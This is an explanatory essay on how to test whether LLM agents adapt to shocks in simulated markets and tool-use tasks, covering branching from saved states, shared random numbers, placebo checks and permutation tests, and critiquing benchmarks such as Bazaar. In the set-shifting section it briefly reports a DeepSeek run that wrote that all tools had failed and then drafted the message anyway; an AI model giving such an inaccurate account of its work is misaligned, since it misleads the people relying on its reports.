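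Qu and Chen checked their judge against one from another model family, which gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.65 over 633 rounds. One of the researchers also rated 50 rounds without knowing which model had produced them, and the correlation with the judges was 0.60. These checks make it unlikely that the low ratings are peculiar to one judge model. But all the raters read the same text, so good writing could have raised all their ratings. A tester could check this by rewriting the same argument in plainer and more polished language and seeing whether the rating changes.

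For a shock test, the judge should also be given the sales record and should rate whether the agent's reasons fit the evidence. A coherence score doesn't measure this, even if the judge ignores style. In a simulated market, the tester can often calculate how likely a shock was at each point instead of using a judge, as in the detection example.

### When calm counts as a virtue

Qu and Chen also score composure, which is meant to catch agents that trade too much when prices swing. They run a regression, which estimates how much more an agent trades, on average, when the market is more volatile. The slope becomes a reaction score:

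reaction = slope / (slope + median trading per round).

Half of composure is 1 minus this number. To apply it to the worked market, count price changes as trading and last month's swing in sales as volatility. The adapter changes its price only once, right after the biggest swing of the year. Its slope is positive and its median change is zero, so its reaction is slope/slope = 1, the worst possible score. The trimmer's price cuts never vary, so its slope is zero and it scores perfectly. The stayer never reacts to anything, so it also counts as perfectly calm. (Strictly, its formula is 0/0.)

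The measure puts the only agent that adapted in last place. It is more reasonable in the market Qu and Chen used, which rose for most of the year and gave agents few reasons to change course for long. In a shock test, the tester should run the regression without the months just after the shock.

The other half of composure gives equal weight to a stable style, stable trading volume, following the signals and keeping to the portfolio's mandate. If this consistency score falls below 0.7, the harness warns the agent and halves the largest change it may make to any holding. An agent that met a shock with a new style and unusually heavy trading could lose the first two parts, leaving it with 0.5 at most. The harness would then restrict its changes when it needed to make the largest ones. If the worked market limited monthly price changes to 10, cutting the price from 60 to 45 would take two months.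 Halving the limit to 5 would make it three.

An agent can also look steady because its software failed. In the live test, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its portfolio unchanged on 9 of 18 days and MiniMax-M3 on 8. Gemini had reached its tool-call limit before it could submit its trades, and MiniMax had returned answers in an invalid format. The harness recorded both kinds of failure as decisions to hold. After it was changed to handle them differently, neither model held again in the last six days. Qu and Chen excluded the failed rounds from the consistency score, and any test of persistence needs to do the same.

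### The case for steady action

Steadiness has some value, because an agent that has stopped operating can't adapt to anything, and stopping is a common failure in these tests. Andon Labs reports that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 tend to use their tools at a constant rate all year. In MerchantBench, agents that used more tools and tried more products generally ended with more money.

Profit alone can miss this failure. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start real businesses with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. A measure of activity would at least have shown that it did so without selling anything.

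Steady decisions also make evidence easier to interpret. When the stayer keeps its price at 60 and sales fall from 40 to 10, the cause must lie outside the firm. If it had raised its price in the same month, it would have had to work out how much of the fall was due to the increase.

Switching products often can also reduce sales. A new product in MerchantBench starts with 20% of normal exposure and takes 14 days to reach 100%, losing about five and a half days of normal sales. But exposure then falls to about 55% over the next 75 days. An agent therefore loses sales if it switches constantly or never switches, which is a sensible design for a test of coherence.

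### What should stay the same

A coherence score should check whether an agent keeps the same goal and the same rule for using evidence, while leaving it free to change its prices, quantities and plan. The people in MerchantBench behaved roughly this way. They kept trying to increase the shop's final assets, but moved to more expensive products as their cash grew and went back to some cheaper ones when the expensive ones sold badly.

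The same rule can produce very different behaviour. As in the detection example, an agent that changes course as soon as doing so raises its expected profit will wait for months after a small fall in demand but only one month after a large one. Judged by its actions alone, it seems too slow to react in the first market and too quick in the second.

A constant rule can still be a bad one, as Opus 4.8 showed with its shrinking shelf. A tester therefore has to check both that the rule stays the same and that the evidence justified it. One way is to ask the agent, before any shock, what its goal is and what sales figures would make it change its plan. The stayer might answer in month 3 that it would cut production after two months with fewer than 20 sales. By the start of month 9 it has seen two such months and is still making 40 units, so it would score badly despite its later arguments about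 a premium product.

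## How can a real response be told from chance?

An agent can say in advance what would make it change its plan and still change the plan for some other reason. The tester therefore has to find out whether the agent would have made the same change without the shock. Suppose demand falls at the start of month 7, and an agent that charged 60 in month 6 charges 51 in month 9. The agent may have responded to the shock, but the trimmer, which cuts its price by 3 every month whatever happens, would also go from 60 to 51 over that period.

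### Other reasons for a price cut

One possible reason is the model's own randomness. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, and each pick influences the later ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found that they typically diverged within the first tokens of the agent's answer. With the temperature set to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely token, the runs still diverged, but later. In one example, two runs matched for 93 tokens and then split. An agent may therefore cut its price in one run and leave it unchanged in another, given the same sales figures.

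Random events in the market can also cause price changes that look like responses to the shock. If only 30 customers happen to turn up in month 7, the agent may cut its price because of the low turnout, and the tester may wrongly attribute the cut to the shock. Or demand may have been falling by one unit a month since January, and the agent may have been lowering its price in response. An agent that trims its price out of habit may do so without any cause in the market.

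A return to the average can also look like a response. Suppose an agent's price varies at random around 60 and happens to be 70 in month 6. The best guess for month 7 is still 60, so the price will probably fall by about 10 with or without a shock. This can mislead testers whenever they choose runs, or the date of the shock, because of an extreme result, such as the firm's best month so far.

Finally, the tester may be looking only at the firms that survived. Suppose ten firms never change anything. Five charge 60 and five charge 45, so their average price is 52.5. After the shock, the firms that charge 60 lose 200 a month until they go bankrupt. The average price is then 45, although no firm has cut its price.

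### Two futures for one firm

If the market is a simulation, the tester can deal with most of these explanations by giving the same firm two futures:

1. Run the firm to the end of month 6 and save its complete state.
2. Continue from the saved state with the shock in one branch and without it in the other.
3. Use the same random events in both branches, so that a lucky month 8 is lucky in both.
4. Repeat both branches, and do the same from other saved states with other seeds.
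5. In each pair, subtract the price change without the shock from the price change with it, and average the results.

Both branches start with the same trend, habits and unusual prices, so subtracting one branch's result from the other's removes their influence on average. Using the same random events in both branches removes much of the random variation in the market. Only repeated runs can average out the model's own randomness. But if all the pairs start from one saved state, the result describes only how the agent behaves after that one history.

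Bankrupt firms have to stay in the comparison. The tester can use each firm's last price before it closed and report the number of closures separately. If some runs must be excluded for technical reasons, the tester should set the exclusion rule before there are any results. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) dropped a run of their simulated tourist town because it had 56 arrivals, just under the minimum of 56.5 they had set in advance.

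The saved state must contain everything that could affect the next decision. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the full conversation, the agent's state, the state of its tools, the simulator's context and the original random seed. In the worked market, this would include cash, stock and the agent's notes. Without the notes, the agent would start both branches having forgotten part of its strategy, and might then give up that strategy more easily.

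Even when a tester restarts from a perfectly saved state, the model may respond differently. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a step is fully predictable only if the model's weights, the input, the method of choosing tokens, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed. A tester who uses a commercial model over the internet usually controls only the input and a few settings.

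This is why a single pair of branches is weak evidence. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, splits a simulation at a chosen step and attributes the whole difference between the branches to the intervention. The branches share the same history, but each makes new calls to the language model after the split, so some of the difference may come from sampling. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a simulated competitor released a strong new model at round 25 of 40. Running it again with the same seed produced different reasoning and a different response, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how firms respond to the release.

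A branch without the shock is also necessary. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) continues a simulated business four times from the same state, saved at a supplier shock on day 60. This is a good way to compare responses to the shock, but it can't show what the agent would have done without the shock, because all four continuations include it.

### Why the same seed isn't enough

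In many simulators, two branches given the same seed stop receiving the same random events soon after they split.

A seed produces a long list of random numbers, and the simulator takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose it uses one number to set each month's demand and one for each unit sold, to decide whether the buyer returns it. Without the shock, the firm sells 40 units in month 7. Counting from the start of that month, the simulator uses number 1 for demand and numbers 2 to 41 for returns, so demand in month 8 depends on number 42. With the shock, the firm sells only 10 units, and demand in month 8 depends on number 12. Demand in month 8 may therefore be high in one branch and low in the other by chance, even though both branches have the same seed.

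Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this problem in simulations of epidemics. A placebo vaccine protects nobody, so it should leave a simulated epidemic unchanged. But if the program draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number. Different people may then fall ill, and the placebo seems to have had an effect. This makes the comparison within each pair of runs misleading, although the average over many seeds would still be right.

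An older partial remedy is to keep a separate list for each type of event. In the example, demand would have its own list, so month 8 would be equally lucky in both branches. The returns would still be mismatched, because the branches sell different numbers of units.

In March 2026, Buffalo and colleagues published a remedy that calculates each random number from the seed and the name of the event. The number for "demand, month 8" under seed 11 is then always the same, however many numbers the simulator has already used. If an event doesn't happen in one branch, the simulator doesn't calculate its number, and the numbers for other events stay the same. Random number generators that work this way already exist, and some are about as fast as ordinary ones.

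The simulator's designer still has to decide what counts as the same event. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient whose appointment is at the same time in both branches but with a different health worker. The patient's luck could belong to the appointment or to the pairing of patient and health worker. Similarly, if a market shock keeps some customers away, the third visitor in month 8 may be a different person in each branch, and the designer must choose whether luck belongs to the person or to the place in the queue. Both choices are coherent, but they answer slightly different questions. The event's name also mustn't include anything the shock can change, such as last month's sales, because the luck would then change with it.

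*MAS4BE* (2026), a simulation of trade between businesses, uses a version of this method. It decides whether an event happens to a merchant by comparing the event's probability with a number calculated from the merchant, the day and the seed. A merchant therefore gets the same number on day 50 in both branches, whatever happened on day 49. If two kinds of event can happen to a merchant on the same day, the calculation should also include the kind of event, or both will depend on the same number.

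Testers can check the simulator with a shock of size zero. They run the shock's code but leave demand unchanged, and they let a simple scripted rule manage the firm so that no language model adds randomness. The branches with and without the shock should then match exactly. If they don't, the two branches are not getting the same random events at the same times. A match doesn't prove that they still will after a real shock.

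### Is a difference of 6 real?

Suppose the tester runs 16 pairs. Between month 6 and month 9, the agent cuts its price by 9 on average with the shock and by 3 without it. The estimated effect of the shock is −9 − (−3) = −6. The best response is a cut of 15, from 60 to 45, so the agent made 40% of the right change. Without the control, the tester would have calculated 60%.

The difference varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

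16 pairs: 8/√16 = 2

4 pairs: 8/√4 = 4

With 16 pairs, the estimated effect of −6 is three standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10.3 to −1.7. With four pairs, the same effect is 1.5 standard errors from zero and the interval runs from about −18.7 to +6.7, so chance could easily explain the result. Even with 16 pairs, a test will miss a true effect of −6 about one time in five.

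The advantage of pairing comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two branches rise and fall together:

variance of the difference = variance with shock + variance without shock − 2 × covariance.

Suppose price changes have a standard deviation of 10 in each branch. If the branches are unrelated, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200, so its standard deviation is about 14. With 16 pairs, the standard error is 3.5, which is too large to be confident about an effect of 6. A covariance of 68 between the branches reduces the variance to 64, which gives the standard deviation of 8 used above. If the random events do not match across branches, the covariance may be close to zero. Buffalo and colleagues point out that it can also be negative, in which case pairing by seed makes the estimate less precise.

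In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured how much sharing random events between runs helps when a language model makes the decisions. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, is very small and was learning to use simulated office tools that sometimes failed at random. Sakib identified each possible failure by the tool, the item it was used on and the number of the attempt, but not the agent's wording, so rephrasing a request couldn't change whether it failed. At the start of training, the random failures accounted for 33–38% of the variation in the agent's success. Sharing them between runs therefore improved a comparison about as much as running 1.5 to 1.6 times as many independent runs. The remaining 62–67% came from the model's own choices and how those choices interacted with the failures. The shares will differ for larger models and for markets, but a tester can measure them in the same way, by running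 the agent several times under each of several sets of random events.

### Looking for effects where there are none

The tester should also run pairs in which neither branch has a shock. Their differences should average close to zero, and their spread shows how far two branches drift apart without a shock. If that spread is nearly 8 as well, most of the variation in the shocked pairs is probably not due to the shock. If the average is clearly not zero, something is wrong with the test, such as a difference in how the software starts the two branches.

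*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds that a program can save and reload, made this kind of check. Across 141,250 comparisons, placebo branches from the same save drifted apart by 0.116 on average, against 0.259 for branches given new random seeds. Just over half of the placebo comparisons showed no drift. The two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but an effect of about 0.1 in a single pair would clearly be unconvincing. The benchmark also compares each altered branch with a reloaded copy, never with the original uninterrupted run. A market test should do the same, because reloading can change what happens next.

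Drift usually grows with time, so a comparison over a short period is often more precise. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a firefighting simulator that can save any moment and the state of its random number generator. Replaying one step with and without an agent's firefighting gave the exact immediate effect of that firefighting under the same random events. Replaying to the end of the episode was much less precise. For one agent, even 256 replays of each of its 20 possible actions were too few to rank the actions reliably. In a market, a shock's effect on next month's price may likewise be clear when its effect on the year's profit is not.

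Invented shock dates are another kind of placebo. The tester takes a run without a shock, pretends that one happened in month 4, and measures the price change as before. The trimmer's price falls from 69 in month 3 to 60 in month 6. This cut of 9 is the same as its cut after the real shock, so the cut after the real shock isn't evidence of a response. The adapter's price doesn't change at the invented date. This check is especially useful for a real shop, where nobody can save the state and run the month again. In a long record, the tester can try many dates. If all the dates were equivalent, the change at the real date would be larger than at all 19 invented dates one time in 20 by chance. The dates need to be far enough apart that no month counts twice.

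### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the observed one. If the shock makes no difference, it doesn't matter which branch in a pair is labeled "shock". Swapping the two labels turns a difference of −6 into +6. The tester tries every combination of swaps and counts how many give an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one.

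Four pairs with differences of −18, −2, −2 and −2 have the same average (−6) and standard deviation (8) as the worked example. Keeping or swapping the labels in each pair gives 16 combinations, and only two are as extreme as the real result: keeping all the original labels and swapping all four. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the shock had no effect, is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. Four pairs can't give a lower value, even if the agent cuts its price in every one. The minimum is 0.031 with six pairs and 0.0039 with nine.

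A simulated town built by Regmi and colleagues shows why a placebo is useful alongside such a test. Its 100 agents work, shop and run businesses. When the researchers replaced the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, all eight measures they compared changed, each with the smallest p-value possible with nine pairs. As a placebo, they changed only the arrangement of agents and places, using six pairs. They concluded that this had no effect, although two of the eight measures reached the smallest p-value possible with six pairs, 0.031. When they removed the agents' memory, again using six pairs, only one measure reached that minimum. The apparent effect of removing memory is therefore no more convincing than that of the placebo, while the effect of changing the model is much clearer.

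A missing response also needs checking. In the same town, a twelvefold increase in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.6, but the agents repriced only about 0.3% of menu items at either level of arrivals. The extra demand clearly reached the businesses, since revenue rose, so a failed shock can't explain why so few prices changed. But the owners may not have considered new prices at all, since agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.

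### An effect from one seed

In the invented four-pair example, one pair contributes three quarters of the effect. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme real case, from training a small language model to play Connect Four with and without extra rewards for individual moves. Each version played 180 games. The version with the extra rewards won 65 and the other won 75, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. The whole gap came from the ten matched games that had different winners, all of which favoured the version without the extra rewards. A test that treats the games as independent gives a p-value of 0.002.

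But the games came from only three training seeds. The gap was 16.7 points in one seed and zero in the other two. All ten games repeated the same pair of move sequences. In one of them, the model proposed a full column three times, so the software chose a legal move for it, which missed an immediate win. A test that counts seeds instead of games gives a p-value of 1, meaning no evidence of a general effect. Luan and colleagues then trained with seven more seeds. The extra rewards helped in two, hurt in two and made no difference in three, with gaps ranging from −17 to +17 points.

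The same mistake is easy to make in a market test. Sixteen pairs that each run for 12 months give 192 monthly comparisons, but these are not separate tests of whether an agent responds, because one that settles on a price of 45 in month 8 will probably charge it in month 9 too. The tester should reduce each pair to one number, show all 16 numbers, and check whether the effect survives without the largest. Runs can differ considerably, as they did in MerchantBench.

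### The set-shifting test

Ye's test of changing tools applies most of this procedure. The agent has to arrange meetings and has three groups of tools, each meant to find a free time. Only group A works for the first 15 turns, and only group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. B keeps working in the control, A works again in the second branch, and C works for the first time in the third. After 25 more turns, the two changed branches each split into three again, for a total of nine endpoints and up to 90 turns on each path. Ye runs this whole tree 16 times per model.

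The main score, called set-shifting accuracy, starts with the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group in each period after the first 15 turns. Multiplying the shares gives the score. An agent that makes 80% of its calls to B in the first of these periods and 50% to C in the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These are the average scores after the first split:

| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
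| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

DeepSeek scored about 0.40 lower after either change than in its control. Ye swapped branch labels within each tree, as in the permutation test above, and got p-values of 0.0006 for the return to A and 0.00006 for the change to C. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the lower scores, and the changes clearly hurt DeepSeek's performance.

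The changes still affected DeepSeek's choice of tools. In the control, 86% of its calls in the last period went to B, so at most 14% can have gone to C. When C was the working group, it received 40%, so the change moved at least 26% of the calls towards the right tools. This average combines very different runs, because DeepSeek tended to use the working group either nearly all the time or hardly at all. In one run, it chose A at the start and stayed with it through the changes to B and C. It wrote in its reasoning that all the tools had failed, then drafted the message anyway.

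Ye also checked whether an agent had settled on B before the split, because otherwise it had no habit to give up. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs, making at least 80% of its calls to B in the five turns before the change. In those runs, whenever DeepSeek failed to try C, it went back to B, which is perseveration in the usual sense. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had settled on B in only two runs each.

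GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 after the return to A and 0.28 in the control, so the change made almost no difference, and the low score doesn't show a failure to adapt. Both scores are low because GPT-5.5 tends to call several groups at once. An agent that always splits its calls equally between two groups scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5 still completed every task after A's return. The change to C had a larger effect, halving its score.

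In a further experiment with eight runs per model, Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups. Averaged over all nine endpoints, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. Part of GPT-5.5's gain arose because the score penalises mixing groups, which the prompt forbids. But the prompt also had a real benefit, as the share of turns in which GPT-5.5 missed the working group after changes to C fell from 18% to zero.

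A clearer error message helped much less. On one path through the test, Ye made failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable instead of just returning a failure. The scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek barely changed, though with only four or five runs per model, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

### Did MiMo adapt, or did it prefer group A?

MiMo is the only model that scored higher after a change than in its control, but that score may overstate how well it adapted. When A started working again, MiMo made 82% of its calls to A. In the control, where B kept working, it made only 40% of its calls to B, so up to 60% may have gone to A even though A didn't work. In a run that Ye describes in detail, MiMo made two calls to A for every call to B just before the split, although A had stopped working 25 turns earlier.

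So most of the 82% could be a standing preference for A. The rise from at most 60% to 82% does show that A's return changed MiMo's calls, but this could happen without MiMo learning anything. An agent that always tries A first and calls B only if A fails will split its calls between the two when B is the working group and make all of them to A when A works. Its share for A rises sharply, even though it follows the same routine in both branches. MiMo's record fits this kind of routine better than it fits an agent that noticed the change and revised its strategy.

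MiMo may prefer A because A worked first, or because of the names and descriptions of A's tools. Ye separated these explanations by giving the tool groups different roles, but only for GPT-5.5 and in only four runs. MiMo's preference may also depend on the agent software. In four runs with different software, MiMo made 56% of its calls to A after A's return, not much more than the 50% it had made to B while B was working.

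In a market test, an agent that prefers low prices will seem to adapt well when demand falls, just as MiMo seemed to adapt when A returned. The tester can expose this preference by adding a shock that raises the best price, like the cost rise that exposed the price-cutter.

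## What happened when customers' preferences changed in a pricing test?

When customers start to want something else, a firm has to change its product, and a lower price may not help. Ahmed and colleagues at Visa built this kind of shock into Bazaar, a pricing test from July 2026. They ran it on 11 models and concluded that the models that learned fastest before the shock were among the worst at adapting to it, and that models noticed their losses quickly but failed to revise their beliefs. The conclusion about fast learners has a statistical problem, and the one about beliefs relies on the agents' notes.

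### The market

The agent is one of four merchants competing for the same 24 customers. In each round, every customer holds a sealed-bid auction. Each merchant offers a product and a price without seeing the other offers, and the customer takes the offer with the highest value minus price. A product has three features, A, B and C, each at a level from 0 to 4, so there are 125 possible products. Over a run of about 80 rounds, the agent makes roughly 1,850 offers. After each offer, it learns the winning merchant, product and price, but not how close its own offer came to winning.

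The three rivals follow fixed rules. Each specialises in one feature, which it can supply cheaply, and always offers level 4 of that feature and nothing else. It starts at $3 above cost, raises its price to a customer after a win and lowers it after a loss, but never charges less than $1 above cost. The agent can't match a rival on that rival's specialty, so it has to win by combining features.

Here is a customer built from the researchers' standard value curves (they also add a little random noise):

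| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of feature A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Value of feature B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Value of feature C | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Agent's cost, for any feature | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9 |

Every product also has a base cost of $70. The agent's best offer has A at level 4, B at 1 and C at 3. It is worth 24 to the customer and costs $84.25 to supply. The strongest rival is the A specialist, whose product is worth 13, so the agent wins if its price is less than $11 above the specialist's.

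Now the customer's values for A and B swap. The agent's old product is worth only 14 to the customer, and the B specialist's is worth 13, so to sell that product the agent would have to charge less than $1 more than the B specialist. Competition from the C specialist keeps the B specialist's price at about $78 or below, and the agent can't get close enough to that price without selling below cost, which the rules forbid. If the agent responds by cutting its price, it will therefore keep losing this customer. If it switches to offering A at level 1 and B at level 4, its costs stay the same and it can win the customer back at the old price.

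Twelve of the customers go through such a swap, four for each pair of features. Each swap happens without announcement in a round between 31 and 40, and the round varies by customer. The other twelve customers keep their preferences and serve as controls. Most models played ten seeds.

### Lost sales and low prices

The oracle in Bazaar sets its price using the customer's values and the rivals' offers in each auction. If the A specialist charges $77.80 in the example, the oracle charges $88.80 and earns $4.55. An agent that charges $87 wins the sale but earns only $2.75, and the $1.80 difference counts as regret from underpricing. If the agent charges $89 instead, it loses the sale, and the whole $4.55 counts as regret from a lost sale. Regret is zero when no profitable offer could have won.

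These are some of the totals per run, with each model's reasoning setting:

| Model | Profit | Share of oracle's profit | Regret from low prices | Regret from lost sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | $2,976 | 32.1% | $3,628 | $2,678 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 31.0% | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 22.5% | $5,058 | $1,570 |
| Opus 4.5 | $1,677 | 18.1% | $4,332 | $3,297 |
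| GPT-5.3 | $1,536 | 16.3% | $4,812 | $3,107 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | $266 | 2.5% | $3,054 | $7,703 |

Even the best agent earned less than a third of what the oracle would have. No real agent could earn that much, because the oracle knows the rivals' prices in advance. Agents also have to charge whole dollars, while the oracle can charge prices like $88.80. Rounding down costs about 50 cents per sale on average, and the oracle earns about $5 per auction in the Opus 4.6 runs, so this restriction lowers profit by perhaps a tenth, far less than the best agent's shortfall of more than two thirds.

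Gemini won 78% of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68%, but Opus earned more because it charged more. GPT-5.4 became better at both winning and pricing when it reasoned more. It won about twice as many auctions, and its regret from low prices fell from about $4.60 to $3.60 per sale. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as turning from a "Loser" into an "Underpricer" because its total regret from low prices rose from $3,054 to $5,058, but that total rose because it made more sales.

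The researchers don't split these totals into the periods before and after the swaps. An agent could have adapted perfectly well and still accumulated most of its regret through 30 rounds of slow learning or by always charging too little.

### How well the agents recovered

Ahmed and colleagues measure recovery as the win rate in each shocked customer's last ten rounds minus the earlier peak. The "peak" is simply the win rate in rounds 26–30, just before the first swaps, so it doesn't exaggerate losses the way each model's single best result would. These are the changes in percentage points for the seven models they report:

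| Model | Average | A and B swap | A and C swap | B and C swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 0.0 | +11.2 | −1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.4 | +4.2 | +8.3 | −8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | 0.0 | −4.2 | −5.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | −11.9 | −14.2 | −23.3 | +1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 | −11.7 | −11.7 | −16.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | −19.2 | −21.7 | −12.5 | −23.3 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 | −10.8 | −22.5 | −24.2 |

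Ranking the models by how well their win rates recovered gives a very different order from ranking them by profit. Opus 4.6 earned the most but finished 12 points below its earlier win rate, while Grok 4.1 recovered fully but earned only $1,197.

These figures probably come from fewer than ten runs. Each type of swap affects four customers, so their last ten rounds give 120 auctions in three runs and 400 in ten. All the figures for individual swap types, except two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, are multiples of 1/120 after rounding, while several don't match any multiple of 1/400. If there were three runs, each average covers only 36 customer histories. A fall of 19 points could then mean that the agent lost nine of these customers for good and gained two others. The standard error would be about 9 points, so the falls of GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 are probably real, but the gap between the two Gemini models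 could easily be chance.

### The comparison with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is an algorithm from 1933 for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three options. One has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, another in 400 of 1,000 and a third in 2 of 5. For each option, the algorithm randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given the option's record, then picks the option with the highest draw. It picks the 600-success option 82% of the time and the barely tested one 18% of the time, because that one might still be the best. It almost never picks the 400-success option, which has clearly done worse than the first.

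In Bazaar, the algorithm keeps such a record for every customer, covering each level of each feature and six possible profit margins. After a swap, it took about 30 rounds to regain its 78% win rate. The best language models needed 5 to 10 rounds, though the paper also gives 10 to 15.

The algorithm adapts slowly because, like UCB, it gives old results full weight. If a feature level has won 25 of 30 auctions, the algorithm's estimate of its success rate falls to 50% only after 20 losses in a row. Russo and colleagues describe versions that give old results less weight, which would have been fairer opponents. The algorithm also learns only whether it won, so its feedback doesn't favor higher margins.

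Even so, it earned $1,426, more than six of the 11 models did at their basic settings. It also recovered completely in the end, while GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 were still 19 points down at the same stage.

### Do fast learners adapt worst?

Ahmed and colleagues measure learning before the shock as the rise in win rate from round 1 to rounds 26–30. GPT-5.3 rose by 46 points and Opus 4.5 by 40, the largest gains, and both recovered badly. The researchers suggest that strong beliefs are hard to revise. The two scores are

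learning = win rate in rounds 26–30 − win rate in round 1

recovery = late win rate − win rate in rounds 26–30.

A higher win rate in rounds 26–30 raises a model's learning score and lowers its recovery score. If a model's win rate in those rounds is 5 points higher than usual by luck, the model seems to have learned 5 points more and recovered 5 points less. Luck alone therefore makes models that seem to learn quickly also seem to adapt poorly.

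If the three win rates vary between models purely by chance, independently and by equal amounts, learning and recovery have a correlation of −0.5. If all models have the same win rate in round 1 and only the other two rates vary this way, the correlation is −0.71. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, derive the same −0.71 for the correlation between any starting value and the change from it, when the starting and final values are unrelated. They mention trials of blood pressure drugs in which the drugs seemed to work better for patients with the highest initial pressure, because those patients improved most, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

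Win rates in Bazaar don't depend only on chance, and a good model should win more than others in both windows, which weakens the effect. But a negative relation can also arise without luck, because a model that wins more customers before the shock has more to lose. If the shock brought all models down to the same win rate, those with the highest rates beforehand would fall the most, even though no model ended up worse than another. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) show how strong such effects can be in *Recovery after stroke*. They simulated patients who all regained the same amount of movement, up to the maximum of the scale. The correlation between initial score and recovery was −0.90, and it was still −0.88 after they shuffled the final scores among the patients.

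So the observed correlation should be compared with what chance would produce, as *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends for stroke research. With only seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.9 to be clearly different from −0.5. Ahmed and colleagues do not report a correlation. They name the two fast climbers and contrast them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

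Gemini's results are a problem for the researchers' claim. All the models started below a 40% win rate, and Gemini won 78% over the whole run. Unless it improved a lot after round 30, it must have risen by nearly 40 points too, about as much as Opus 4.5. The researchers also report that Gemini levelled off earlier than the others. So it was a fast learner in the usual sense, and it recovered best. Their learning score measures how far a model climbed, so it doesn't distinguish a model that reached 75% in round 10 from one that needed all 30 rounds.

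The unshocked customers could have helped settle the matter. If GPT-5.3's win rate among them had also fallen by 10 points, for example, the swaps would explain only about 9 points of its 19-point drop. The researchers could also have measured learning on the unshocked customers and recovery on the shocked ones, so that a lucky streak with one group couldn't affect both scores. Chiolero and colleagues describe a similar remedy, measuring the starting value a second time, and warn that it makes the estimated relation too weak.

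But Ahmed and colleagues don't report results for the unshocked customers, and nothing in their appendices rules out a chance relation between learning and recovery. They show that the shocked and unshocked groups were similar in total value, so the unshocked customers are suitable controls. They also show that the ranking of the best models by profit is stable across seeds, but this isn't evidence of how learning relates to recovery. Two further experiments, with different costs and customers, contain no shocks.

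The controls would also need careful handling, because the agent writes one overall strategy for all 24 customers. An agent that overreacts to losing the shocked customers may also cut its prices for the others.

### The notes

After each auction, the agent writes down what it believes about that customer, and after each round it revises its written overall strategy. It can look up both later. By round 30, many of these notes are instructions to change nothing. In one run, Opus 4.6 listed all 24 customers with a product and price for each, under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE ANYTHING".

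Such a note is reasonable before the shock, when the agent is winning. But notes in Bazaar can influence the agent's behaviour as well as describe it, so this instruction could become harmful when the agent reads it again after the customer has changed.

In the most extreme case, Sonnet 4.6 sold one customer a product with A at level 4 and C at level 3 for $85. It won 30 of the 34 rounds before the shock and called the offer "permanently locked-in". Then the customer's preferences for A and B swapped. Sonnet described its first loss as "a significant anomaly after 29 consecutive wins" and lowered its price by $1. After five losses, it decided that its rivals must have a lower base cost, although all four merchants have the same base cost. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it was allowed to charge and lost all 35 remaining rounds.

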